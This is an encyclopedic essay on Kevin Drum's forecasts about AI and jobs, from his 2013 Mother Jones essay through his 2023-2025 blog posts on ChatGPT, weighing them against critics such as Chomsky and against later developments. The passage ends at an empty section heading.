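# Kevin Drum on ChatGPT and large language models, 2022 to 2025

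## Kevin Drum, his blog and his forecasts before ChatGPT

Kevin Drum (1958–2025) was an American political blogger who believed that computers would eventually do nearly all paid human work, and that many of his readers would live to see it. He was arguing this at length by 2013. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, was much better evidence for his view than any he'd had before. In 2023 and 2024 he defended that view on his site, jabberwocking.com, against economists, linguists and other bloggers.

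Drum knew the software business from its marketing side. He studied journalism, graduated into the recession of 1981, took a job at RadioShack and later wrote user manuals for a technology company. Paul Glastris, who later hired him, recalled in the Washington Monthly (2025) that Drum then spent two decades in the industry. Drum started the blog Calpundit in his spare time in 2001, wrote Political Animal for the Washington Monthly from 2004, often publishing a dozen posts a day, and moved to the magazine Mother Jones in 2008. In 2021 he began blogging independently at jabberwocking.com, and he continued until a few days before his death on March 7, 2025. He liked charts and writing about fields outside his own. Daniel Drezner, in *Kevin Drum, R.I.P*, singles out a 2013 Mother Jones essay that traced the American crime wave of the 1970s to 1990s to lead in car exhaust. Drum published his first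 long essay on robots in the same magazine that year.

### The lake that fills overnight

That essay, *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?* (2013), was online by May 13, when Hallie Siegel (2013), an editor at the robotics site Robohub, linked to it. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, quotes the essay's opening, in which softball-sized computers are smarter than humans by 2040 and nobody needs to work.

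The case rests on Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every eighteen months to two years. Drum asked readers to imagine Lake Michigan empty in 1940. You pour in one fluid ounce of water, eighteen months later two ounces, eighteen months after that four, and so on. By 1970 you have poured in enough to fill a swimming pool, and in 2010 the lake bed still has only a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the water is 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

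The full lake stands for the human brain, whose power Drum put at about 10 petaflops, or ten quadrillion calculations a second. After interviewing him, Molly Wood (2013) reported in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* that he expected the average computer to match it by 2025. Ordinary computers that year fell short by a factor of a hundred or more. Even if the brain needs ten times as much computing as Drum supposed, the predicted date slips by only five years, because computing power grows tenfold in just over three doublings.

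The analogy also gave readers a way to interpret the weak AI of the day. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes Drum's estimate that computers had reached a thousandth of the brain's power, not much more than a hamster's. In a companion post, *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), he admitted that driverless cars and IBM's quiz-playing Watson looked like "pretty weak tea" as examples of AI, but called them mileposts and signs of "how close we are". The weakness of AI at the time couldn't show whether Drum was right, though, because someone who thought the lake would never fill would also have expected a nearly dry bed in 2010.

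The more damaging complaint was about software. Quartz's *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when* pointed out that computers had matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build a robot that could live like a bee. Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law, by Quartz's count, and one sentence on the difficulty of writing the programs. He had still concluded that true AI, his phrase for a machine able to do anything a human brain can do, would "very likely be here within a couple of decades".

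For the economy he had two sorts of claim. One was about the future: driverless cars would begin putting taxi and truck drivers out of work in about a decade, as Drum wrote in the essay, and mass unemployment would start in "2030 or so". The other was that automation had been nibbling at American jobs since about 2000. He listed five symptoms:

- a falling share of the population in work
- fewer job openings
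- flat middle-class incomes
- companies hoarding cash and investing less
- a shrinking share of national income going to workers, which had long stood near 70 percent

Drum conceded that most of these had several causes, including the aging of the population. The LessWrong thread's author looked at the chart behind the last one and thought the decline went back to the late 1960s or early 1970s, which would make it poor evidence of anything that began in 2000. Drum himself wrote in the companion post that he had not proved his case: "Not by a mile." He meant the piece to provoke, and it did. Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* called the essay influential and its author technophobic.

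In *Is Our Robot Future Really All That Speculative Anymore?*, a January 2014 Mother Jones post, Drum sorted the doubters into four groups. He thought those who expected Moore's law to fail had a plausible point. He dismissed those who thought the brain too mysterious to imitate, and considered the argument that "it's never happened before" understandable but lazy. He put himself in the last group, which accepted that AI was coming but preferred not to think about it, because he was not ready to give up the standard liberal social program and "might be wrong about AI".

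### Dates for everything

Drum returned to the subject at length in Mother Jones in October 2017. He told readers that robots would take their jobs within 40 years, whatever those jobs were, and that perhaps half of them would be out of work within 20.

Drum repeated the hardware argument with a different timetable, now estimating the brain's computing power at 10 to 50 petaflops. He predicted that visible progress toward AI would begin around 2025, that machines would have a tenth of the brain's power a decade later, and that full human-level AI would follow a decade after that, in about 2045. Tenfold growth in ten years means doubling roughly every three years, which is slower than the Moore's law he was invoking. The timetable also seems inconsistent with his remark that the fastest computer of 2017, with more than ten million processing cores, already had about as much power as a brain.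 The two are consistent only if the timetable describes machines far cheaper than that computer, which had cost over $100 million.

Price had become central to Drum's argument. He expected the same power to cost under $1 million within ten years, when thousands of teams could test AI software on hardware able to compete with a human brain. He went further in *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (July 2018), calculating that the price of computing had fallen about sevenfold in four years and predicting that brain-scale machines would be affordable for "just about any AI researcher who wants one" in another decade or so. But he thought software was "almost certainly the gating item" and true AI was still two or three decades off, somewhere between 2038 and 2048. This partly answers Quartz, because cheap hardware raises the number of people trying to write the software from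 a couple of hundred to tens of thousands. Drum said his estimate of how long they would need was a guess.

In the 2017 essay he also predicted the order in which jobs would be automated. He used economists' standard division of work into routine or nonroutine and physical or cognitive, and expected routine work, whether physical or cognitive, to be automated first.

| When | Work that AI could fully take over |
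|---|---|
| During the 2020s | Speech transcription, translation, commercial driving, retail sales |
| By the mid-2030s | All routine work, such as ditch digging, truck driving, accounts payable and telephone sales |
| During the 2040s | Nonroutine work, such as that of surgeons, novelists, construction workers and police officers |
| By about 2060 | Any task that people do |

Most of these dates come from a survey of machine-learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale, and they are estimates of when a machine could do the work, not of when employers would stop hiring people. The same researchers thought it might take another century before everyone was jobless. Drum found that "hardly any solace". He inferred from their dates that nearly all normal jobs would be gone by about 2060, because a robot as capable as a person would also be cheaper and more reliable, and could work 168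 hours a week.

In 2017 Drum responded to two objections that people would raise again after ChatGPT appeared. The first was that computers would only *act* intelligent without being so. Drum called this a tedious philosophical point, since an employer cares about what a machine can do and not whether it has a soul. The second came from the journalist James Surowiecki, who had written in Wired that if automation were transforming the economy, productivity would be rising sharply and jobs would be getting scarcer, and neither was happening. Drum replied that "We don't have AI yet", so of course nobody was losing a job to it. This reply is consistent with his lake analogy, but it also means he was asking people to prepare for something that, by his own account, would barely show in the statistics until it had nearly arrived.

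In a follow-up the same month, *Wanted: Conservative Takes on the Robot Revolution* (2017), he conceded that progress might "hit a brick wall in 2020" and not even produce driverless cars, though he wouldn't have bet heavily on it.

### What ChatGPT was

The wall did not appear, and the next big advance came from a direction that neither essay had singled out. ChatGPT is a chat window on top of a large language model (LLM). Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In symbols, it estimates

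P(next word | all the words so far),

and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates, one for each word. Training consists of running the program over an enormous amount of human writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the words people really wrote come out as more probable. There are a great many parameters: *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism*, a plain-language explainer, gives 65 billion for LLaMA, a model from Facebook. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the end, and runs again on the slightly longer text.

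Predicting the next word can yield an essay because each prediction takes in so much of the preceding text. *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part one)*, on the blog emptywheel, compares ChatGPT with an older toy called Kant Generator Pro, which related each word only to the next and used only the words in Kant's works. Systems like ChatGPT look back over many words, and which word is likely after several paragraphs on the French Revolution depends on grammar, on the argument so far and on what happened in 1789. A program that predicts well has to pick up all these kinds of regularities. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with nonsense. LLMs could still use the remaining patterns to recover much of the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

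Without further training, an LLM continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT to answer instead, using sample answers and people's ratings of its replies.

At its release ChatGPT could write fluently on almost any subject, at what Drum judged to be high-school level, but it was bad at arithmetic. Training it to produce probable sentences made it fluent, but also led it to make things up, because a false sentence can be just as probable as a true one. The first version couldn't search the web to check its claims. One reader of Drum's blog reported that a colleague had asked ChatGPT for an essay on their small research field and got one on a different, better-known topic, with references to publications that didn't exist.

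The early press was split, often within a single article. The linguistics blog Language Log collected headlines in *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, including Mashable's "amazing, creative, and totally wrong" from December 3, 2022. By February, according to the same blog's *Bing gets weird — and (maybe) why* (2023), people had spent weeks either praising ChatGPT or showing that it could make serious mistakes of fact or logic. *Collections* (2023), a teacher's essay that one of Drum's commenters cited against him, objected instead that people who thought ChatGPT had "solved" essay writing misunderstood what essays are for.

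### The posts on jabberwocking.com

Drum was impressed by large language models. In six of his many posts from 2023 and 2024, he argued with people who were less impressed, each time starting from something someone else had written. Approximate dates below are based on events mentioned in the post or by its readers, or on the post's place in the blog's sequential numbering.

- *AI is still not here. But it's getting damn close*, probably late January 2023. Drum agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen that LLMs are about to change a great deal, and moves lawyers toward the front of the line for replacement. He is still waiting for version 4 of ChatGPT, so the post precedes GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14.
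- *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, about March 8, 2023. This is a same-day answer to a New York Times article by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two other researchers. Readers of the site MetaFilter were already arguing about that article early on March 8, in *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023).
- *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, July 2023. Drum replies to the financier Steven Rattner, who expected new jobs to replace the old ones as they always had. A reader's comment links to a Reuters story of July 10.
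- *AI video isn't perfect yet. So what?* (2024), February 2024. The blogger Atrios had doubted that OpenAI's new video generator would be of much use. Drum counts 15 months since the release of ChatGPT.
- A reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, March 2024. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, had appealed on March 17 to comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing where the better producer would give up more by doing the task.
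- *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, spring 2024, probably late April. The economist Alex Tabarrok had worried about AI cashiers doing low-productivity work. Drum agrees that cashiers and truck drivers will lose their jobs, and adds that "Bloggers and university professors are in AI's gunsights too."

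## Whether ChatGPT was a step towards human-level intelligence

Drum saw ChatGPT as a sign that AI was on course, but not as true AI. He titled one early post *AI is still not here. But it's getting damn close*, and in July 2023, in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, he was still writing about what would follow "if we eventually develop" true AI. He quoted with approval Tyler Cowen's remark that LLMs don't develop smoothly but are "like a larva due to sprout into a butterfly".

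Drum also did not announce that his forecasts had come true, though he could have made a decent case. In 2017 he had predicted that visible progress toward AI would begin around 2025, and ChatGPT arrived more than two years before that. In his March 2024 reply to Noah Smith he wrote only that "I've long argued" AI would eventually be better than people at everything. In 2018 he had expected true AI somewhere between 2038 and 2048. But in *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, an early January 2025 response to OpenAI's chief executive, he said he would "stick with 2033" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human level. He now expected something more difficult at least five years sooner. He gave no reasons for the date, and one reader asked whether he had pulled it out of the ether. Drum thought he might just live to see it, at 74, but he died two months after the post.

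Drum and his opponents disagreed about whether a program that writes fluently by predicting words is partway to intelligence or has gone down a dead end. ChatGPT's fluent writing couldn't settle that, because both sides could account for it. Few of his opponents denied that it wrote fluently, and Chomsky himself counted it among the "marvels of machine learning".

### Mimicry and understanding

Drum often heard the complaint that LLMs merely mimic human speech through correlations and pattern matching, without true understanding. He called this laughable: "That's what most humans do too." He also thought, as he had in 2017, that it didn't matter whether a machine truly understood. In his view, one that wrote better sonnets than Shakespeare or designed better moon rockets than NASA would be as useful as a person "regardless of what's going on inside", and consciousness was overrated.

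Drum was right that consciousness is irrelevant to jobs, the question he cared about most, but he conflated it with understanding. Employers have good reason to care about understanding if it means something that shows up in the work, such as noticing a contradiction or coping with an unusual case. One of Drum's readers had heard of someone who asked ChatGPT to prove that the square root of 2 is rational, then that it is irrational, and it produced a supposed proof each time. Judged purely by output, as Drum wanted, the program of early 2023 often failed. His case therefore had to depend on its successors doing better, which he also argued they would, pointing out that the Model T wasn't as good as a Corvette.

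Judging by output is also difficult because conversation impresses people too easily. Users in the MetaFilter thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* brought up ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's sentences back into questions. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A chat that feels intelligent is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. A moon rocket that flies would be strong evidence, but in early 2023 Drum only had chats and school essays to go on.

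### Chomsky's case and Drum's reply

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) gave a more careful version of the complaint in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They accepted that machines might one day think, writing "That day may come," but said it could not come while programs like ChatGPT dominated the field.

Their central distinction was between prediction and explanation. Suppose you are holding an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. It covers what would have happened in other circumstances and what could not have happened at all. They argued that machine learning produces only descriptions and predictions, with no hypotheses about causes or laws.

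They connected this to Chomsky's theory of language. A child picks up a grammar quickly from very little data, which Chomsky explains by an inborn "universal grammar" that limits the languages a human can learn. A program like ChatGPT needs vastly more data. According to the op-ed, it also learns languages that are impossible for humans as easily as it learns real ones, just as it can learn either that the earth is round or that it is flat. On this argument, the program has no way to rule anything out.

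Their first example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. A program might well interpret it by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other, and conclude that John refuses to talk to people. In their second example, Watumull, who directs AI work at a technology company, asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT summarized both sides and said it had no personal perspective. The three authors called this a kind of amorality, but also said that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects. The conversation is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's choices than about what an LLM can do.

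Drum published *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us* the same day. The op-ed's claim that such programs have "ineradicable defects" almost made him weep, because he thought people so plainly have them too. In his view, human intelligence consists largely of "crude pattern matching and unreliable induction", and people often have no idea why they do what they do. Natural selection produced a brain good at gossip and hunting in groups, and we can barely get it to solve differential equations. He argued that if a crude text predictor can write essays that look human, perhaps we can learn something from that about how humans write them.

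Much of this doesn't address whether a machine can explain things. Even if most human thinking is crude pattern matching, Newton still came up with a theory of gravity. Human brains are flawed and can also explain things, but it doesn't follow that a flawed machine can. Drum also needed to claim that explanation consists of a great many crude operations, and that predicting text puts them together in the right way. The first part is plausible, since brains must do it somehow, but he offered no argument for the second.

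He did better when he asked why sophisticated thinking should have to work the way ours does, saying roughly that we don't build airplanes that flap their wings. The analogy works well against the parts of the op-ed that list differences between people and programs. It is inefficient for a program to need a vast library of text when a child needs only a few years of conversation, but the program may still reach the same ability. An ability to learn impossible languages is a good reason to doubt that LLMs work as a model of how children learn, but it isn't obviously a defect in a tool. The analogy is weaker against the point about explanation. Airplanes still have to generate lift, and Chomsky was claiming that explanation is just as necessary to thinking and that these programs could not do it.

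Drum also couldn't see why explanation should be impossible for all models of this kind. Chomsky and his colleagues inferred what the programs must lack internally from the fact that they learn to predict, which left a gap in the argument. A program that has to predict the next line of a physics solution would do much better if it had picked up some of the physics. One self-described layperson on MetaFilter thought Chomsky was "much too confident" about what neural networks are or aren't doing internally, and this seems right. Another user typed in the sentence about John 37 minutes after the thread opened, and ChatGPT interpreted it correctly. One trial on one sentence shows little about syntax in general, but the op-ed reproduced a long conversation about Mars and no test of its main linguistic example.

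### Ceilings, compute and data

The technical objections Drum encountered were that Moore's law was dead, that deep learning had trouble scaling, and that machine learning in general could only go so far. He rejected them as applied to ChatGPT, and said that even if they were all true, it would only mean that researchers kept coming up with new kinds of models as earlier ones reached their limits. He asked how else people had expected AI to advance.

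Drum expanded on this view a year later in *AI video isn't perfect yet. So what?*. Atrios had pointed out that removing a sixth finger from a generated video could be more trouble than it was worth, and that "some things need to be better than pretty good to be useful." Drum replied that neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections adjust during training, came first and eventually topped out. Deep learning, which stacks such units in many layers, replaced them and topped out too. He expected LLMs, which are built on deep learning, to top out as well, but by then the processing power available to train and run AI would have grown another thousandfold and made possible "an even better model based on LLMs".

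This is a good reply to anyone who treats the limits of one method as the limits of the whole field, but a weaker one to Atrios, who was talking about a threshold of usefulness. Drum admitted in his own post that driverless cars had seemed "almost there" for the better part of a decade, which counts against his argument. His forecast also rests on only two past successions, though in the Luddites post he had mocked people for predicting the effects of AI from a single industrial revolution, asking why anyone thought "n=1" was predictive. The reader PaulDavisThe1st expressed the doubt well, saying that incremental improvements sometimes get you all the way, and sometimes make you much better at climbing a tree but no closer to the moon.

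Drum's pattern might be more than a coincidence. A commenter at the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested in 2026 that AI companies are content to enlarge existing models while that works, and that if it stopped working, they could all start looking for a new method at the same time. Reaching a limit would then prompt the effort needed to get past it, if there is a way past.

Drum sometimes stated the growth as a number. In the early 2023 post he wrote that AI's capabilities would be nearly a thousand times greater in ten or fifteen years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so this means doubling every twelve to eighteen months, which is roughly Moore's law. The number would be a definite claim about compute, but it isn't one about capabilities, because nobody has a unit for measuring how many times better one essay is than another.

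His readers' best objection was that something other than compute might be lacking. Under the Chomsky post, a reader called golack compared training to averaging noisy measurements. The random error in an average of n readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each halving of the error takes four times as many readings. In golack's words, "Training sets have to grow exponentially for linear improvements." Chatbots had already used much of the available text, golack argued, so the world was close to "peak ChatBot". OpenAI released GPT-4 within about a week. By spring 2024, readers of *AI is going to replace low-wage workers* were saying that the companies had run out of data, and that training models on text written by other models was like a snake eating its tail.

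Other readers thought the shortage was of data or research. Under the video post, kahner wrote that LLMs could start from most of what people had ever written, but a company teaching a car to drive had to collect its data on real roads, in "slow meat time". When someone proposed training on simulations instead, kahner replied that building a good enough simulation would require the same real-world data. KenSchulz, who had spent a career doing research on human subjects, said Drum constantly made the mistake of treating such problems as a lack of computation. Drum had looked forward to AI teachers that would adapt to each pupil, but KenSchulz guessed that learning how to do this well would take several more centuries of research.

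Later developments support Drum's view about text and his readers' view about meat time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The newsletter Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* judged o1 to be more than an incremental improvement on GPT-4, unlike every other new model the newsletter had reviewed in the previous nine months. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the method behind such models in a December 2025 review of the year, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Developers give an LLM problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and use the results to train it. The models then "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, including breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

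This gets around the shortage of text because the model's own attempts become the training material. The checker identifies the wrong ones, so the model isn't just training on its own unfiltered output. In effect, developers can use compute to produce data. The result was also quite close to what Drum had predicted in February 2024, a better kind of model based on LLMs, although it arrived in seven months and without a thousandfold increase in compute. But the method depends on a quick and cheap check, and no computer can determine in a few seconds whether a nine-year-old taught fractions in a new way will still remember them next spring.

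### The capability forecasts in December 2026

In March 2023 Drum wrote that ChatGPT's high-school-level text would probably give way to college-level and then PhD-level text "in a few more years". Eighteen months later the mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The model needed a lot of hints and did not come up with the key ideas on its own.

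By late 2026 that was badly out of date. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Subhash Khot had proposed it in 2002, and nobody had proved or refuted it since. Few people with PhDs ever do anything comparable. Drum's forecast came true in under four years, at least for mathematics. But the forecast covered almost every subject, and mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a proof.

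The proof also counts heavily against Chomsky. The op-ed called programs like ChatGPT "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The Unique Games result is about that distinction. It implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which experts take to mean that no fast method can do it. A defender of the op-ed could fairly say that a proof is not a causal explanation of why apples fall, and that a model trained on checked answers is no longer a pure text predictor. But such models are still machine learning programs descended from ChatGPT, and the op-ed held that this line of work could not lead to real understanding.

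Drum firmly said "never" only once, in a joke about arithmetic. He wrote that ChatGPT would never recreate Newton's physics because arithmetic was, oddly, among its "current weak spots". The weakness is less odd given that an LLM writes from left to right. To work out 47 × 86, for example, you can multiply 47 by 80 to get 3,760, which begins with a 3, but adding 47 × 6, or 282, brings the total to 4,042. A program that answers at once has to write the 4 before it has done the addition that produces it. The difficulty mostly disappears if the program writes out the intermediate steps first, as newer models learned to do, so Drum was right to call the weakness "current".

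In late December 2024 Drum returned to the subject in *The good and the ugly of AI performance*, using charts from Stanford's AI Index for that year. He reported that AI had reached human level at practically everything except high-level mathematics, where it had gone "from nothing to 90% in only two years". The reader shaldengeki objected that the mathematics test used 12,500 questions with public solutions, so companies could train their models on the answers. This was a serious objection to the chart, but it doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved.

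The "ugly" in the title was reliability. Drum wrote that even good models made things up 20 percent of the time, and that nobody could rely on AI for anything serious until someone fixed this. About a week later he forecast superintelligence by 2033, which puzzled at least one reader, but the two claims were compatible because he had called unreliability the biggest *short-term* weakness. He had written the previous spring that the limitations of current models "won't last long".

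This problem has lasted. In October 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn analyzed a database of court filings that contained material invented by AI. In a passage Willison quoted, she called it a scandal that cheap AI tools had betrayed so many people who were representing themselves because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Mathematicians are better protected, since they can have a computer check a proof line by line. Drum was too optimistic about how soon the problem would go away, but he also overestimated what it would prevent, since an unreliable model can still do very serious work where people can check its results well.

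Drum's boldest forecast, in the video post, was that LLMs could improve at half their recent rate and still be heading to "take over the world by the end of the decade". The reader name99 complained that nobody knows what taking over the world means, and invited Drum to predict something checkable, such as the share of Google searches that would pass through an LLM. But the forecast does have one testable implication. From February 2024 to the end of 2029 is 70 months. If half the pace would be enough over 70 months, the full pace should be enough over 35, which is January 2027. LLMs' results in mathematics in 2026 show no sign that progress has slowed, but people still run the world's governments and companies. LLMs may yet take over by Drum's deadline, which is three years away, but he was wrong to think that half the recent rate of improvement would be enough.

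## Which jobs would go first, and when

Drum followed AI mainly because of what it would do to jobs, and ChatGPT changed his mind about which ones it would take first. In *AI is still not here. But it's getting damn close*, he wrote that AI might take better-paid jobs before low-level ones, the reverse of what most people had assumed. Moving around in the real world is one of the hardest things for AI, so he thought it more likely to become a great lawyer than a great police officer.

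Drum expected AI to have the least trouble with jobs that take a lot of knowledge but happen mostly in the digital world, such as law, diagnostic medicine, university teaching and "writing of all kinds". He expected policing, ditch digging, plumbing, short-order cooking and primary education to take longer. The split between university and primary teaching is reasonable, because a professor can lecture through a screen but a class of six-year-olds needs an adult in the room.

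Drum gave a timeframe only for lawyers. He "wouldn't be surprised" if AI took "only a few years" to put them almost entirely out of business, apart from the 10 percent or so who work in courtrooms. Those would follow shortly afterward, because a courtroom is a fairly constrained and formal real-world setting.

A reader called rrhersh thought this misunderstood what lawyers do. A friend of rrhersh's, a criminal defense lawyer, got a call about a man jailed for drunk driving, but some of his relatives preferred an expensive old firm. Its lawyers spent about two weeks dropping judges' names and got nowhere. The family then went back to the friend, who phoned a few people she knew, and the man was out in a couple of hours. Another reader, cld, replied that releasing a prisoner is almost entirely clerical and so ideal work for an AI. Perhaps it is, but the friend's calls still depended on knowing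 people, even though they happened outside a courtroom. Drum's 10 percent is probably too low for the share of lawyers whose work depends on such contacts.

### What a thousandfold improvement would do to jobs

Drum backed up his forecast with the nearly thousandfold growth in capabilities that he expected. Suppose that legal ability could be measured, and that it really did double every 12 to 18 months, as his figure implies. Between late January 2023 and early December 2026 it would have grown somewhere between sixfold and fourteenfold. If jobs shrank in proportion, a firm that had 100 lawyers at the start would now have between 7 and 17. But there is no reason to expect jobs to shrink in proportion:

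workers needed = (pieces of work customers buy × human hours per piece) ÷ hours each person works

AI reduces the human hours needed for each piece of work, but only for the tasks it can take over. A contract dispute might take a lawyer 40 hours, with 30 spent on research and drafting and 10 on talking with the client and the other side. A machine that does all the research and drafting instantly still leaves 10 hours of work, and so does one a thousand times more powerful if it can't do the talking. Customers may also buy more when prices fall. If a dispute costs a quarter as much and clients bring four times as many, every lawyer keeps a job.

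One of Drum's readers, dvhall99, who had worked in advertising, wrote that if AI makes people twice as productive, it will cut employment in their fields by half. Desktop publishing had done something similar to typesetters and paste-up artists. Employment would fall by half if customers wanted no more work than before. Another reader, dausuul, thought AI could handle 95 percent of a given job pretty easily, but that the difficult 5 percent is scattered unpredictably through the rest, so an employer can't simply give that part to a person and leave everything else to the machine.

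Drum could fairly answer that this only delays the job losses, because once each piece of work takes no human hours, it doesn't matter how much customers buy. But he also predicted when jobs would go. That depends on when AI can do the last awkward tasks in a job, which can't be predicted from the growth rate of compute.

### Cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers

By spring 2024 Drum again expected low-wage jobs to be among the first to go. Tabarrok had seen shops with AI cashiers, and others with human cashiers who worked by video from countries such as the Philippines for much lower pay. He feared that shops would choose the AI. In *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, Drum replied that AI would be confined to low-productivity work only in the short run. He expected it to replace cashiers (3 million in the United States), truck drivers (2 million) and grounds maintenance workers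 (1 million). He wrote that this was "still a few years away from happening in volume", but that it would make millions of people unemployable. The three groups total six million people, or about 4 percent of American workers.

This is hard to square with what he had written some fifteen months earlier. Groundskeeping is outdoor work on varied, uneven terrain, and ditch digging was on his list of hard jobs for much the same reason. He didn't say what had changed. Perhaps he no longer thought the order mattered much, since "a few years" from early 2023 and "a few years" from spring 2024 are nearly the same date. But if groundskeepers and lawyers lose their jobs at about the same time, the physical world can't be much of an obstacle to automation. The reader brainscoop stayed closer to Drum's earlier view, and thought groundskeepers were a lot safer than lower-tier lawyers and coders.

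Cashiers are a more plausible case, because much of the job is handling information. But every cashier job Crissa had held also included cleaning the floor, stocking shelves and helping confused customers. Drum had treated supermarket cashiers' jobs as doomed for years. In Mother Jones' *Artificial Intelligence Is Coming Whether You Like It Or Not* (2017), he pointed to the self-checkout machines in nearly every supermarket near him and added, "So sorry about all those nice union jobs as checkers and baggers." Seven years later, by his own count, there were still three million cashiers. Self-checkout is also not a very good example of AI, since it mostly gets the customer to do the scanning. The reader golack reported that stores were removing the machines because they saved little and made it too easy to walk out without paying.

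The table sets both posts beside the October 2017 essay in Mother Jones, where Drum had sorted jobs by whether they were routine.

| Work | October 2017 | Early 2023 | Spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | During the 2020s | Driving is hard for AI, but "making good progress" | A few years |
| Digging and groundskeeping | By the mid-2030s | Late | A few years |
| Short-order cooking | 2040s | Late | Not mentioned |
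| Policing | 2040s | Late | Not mentioned |
| Medicine | 2040s | Early, for diagnosis | Not mentioned |
| Teaching | 2040s | Early for universities, late for primary schools | Professors "in AI's gunsights too" |
| Writing | 2040s | Early | Bloggers "in AI's gunsights too" |

Drum's forecast changed most in 2023, when he began ranking jobs by whether they required a body rather than whether they were routine. He now expected writers and doctors to lose their jobs perhaps fifteen years earlier, and ditch diggers later. This moved the kind of people who read and write blogs from late in the order to early. Cooks and police officers were among the last to go under both rules. Throughout, he maintained that AI would eventually take practically everyone's job.

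His earlier argument about truck drivers held up less well. In Mother Jones' *Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025* (2017), he had argued that AI able to drive a truck would very quickly learn to do lots of other things, including any job a displaced driver might look for. Instead, AI learned to write essays and computer programs while most trucks still had drivers. Drum sensibly explained in 2023 why driving was so hard, but this meant that the arrival of driverless trucks could no longer serve as a warning that other jobs would soon follow.

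He was vaguer about when mass unemployment would start. His 2013 essay put it at "2030 or so". The 2017 post has 2025 in its headline but "about ten years away", or 2027, in its text. In *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, from July 2023, he predicted that true AI would cause mass unemployment but gave no date. He thought true AI would leave people virtually nothing to do, so his January 2025 date of 2033 for superintelligence implies that most jobs would be going by about then.

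### Lawyers and doctors

The forecast about lawyers soon seemed to get some support. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Eric Martínez found in 2024 that OpenAI's comparison relied heavily on people retaking the exam after failing it. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers, and at about the 48th and the 15th among people who passed. The correction was useful, but today's models are far better than GPT-4, and lawyers' jobs depend on more than the ability to pass the bar exam.

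Many lawyers shared some of Drum's expectations. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, one prominent lawyer argued that AI could already replace law clerks, and another predicted that it could replace traditional lawyers by 2035. But the newsletter also reports that corporate legal fees keep rising, and that partners at large firms now charge more than $2,300 an hour. Partners' rates could rise while firms hired fewer juniors, so these fees don't measure employment, though they don't suggest a profession that is almost out of business. Drum said only that he wouldn't be surprised if most lawyers had just a few years left, but as a forecast this was wrong. Nearly four years later, the United States has more than a million lawyers.

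A Lawfare podcast discusses several reasons why AI hasn't made legal work cheap. In most places only licensed lawyers may practice law, and people still have to oversee AI's output. In litigation, if AI lets one side file more motions and read more documents for the same money, the other side has to respond, so both sides can end up doing more work. In terms of the equation above, AI reduces the hours per piece of work, and lawyers then create more pieces.

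Drum's early list also included diagnostic medicine, and radiology ought to be its most vulnerable specialty, since radiologists spend much of their time reading images on a screen. In June 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted, that radiology had embraced AI but its workforce was growing. As far as he could tell, nobody had identified any task at which human radiologists still beat AI. Narayanan suggested that thinking of jobs as bundles of tasks may leave something out. He noted that people rarely believe their own job can be broken up this way, but find it plausible for jobs they understand less well. That seems a fair criticism of Drum's view of lawyers, and of the 40-hour contract dispute above.

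In a BMJ Future Health column (2026), the doctor Helen Salisbury noted that ChatGPT scored over 95 percent on the US medical licensing exam, but that chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35 percent of cases in a study where they dealt with real people. Written exam questions include the relevant symptoms, but a patient may not mention them. Drum may have overlooked how much of diagnosis consists of getting information out of a worried person, since he assumed that it happens mostly in the digital world. Newer models may well be better at asking about symptoms.

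### Hiring and unemployment

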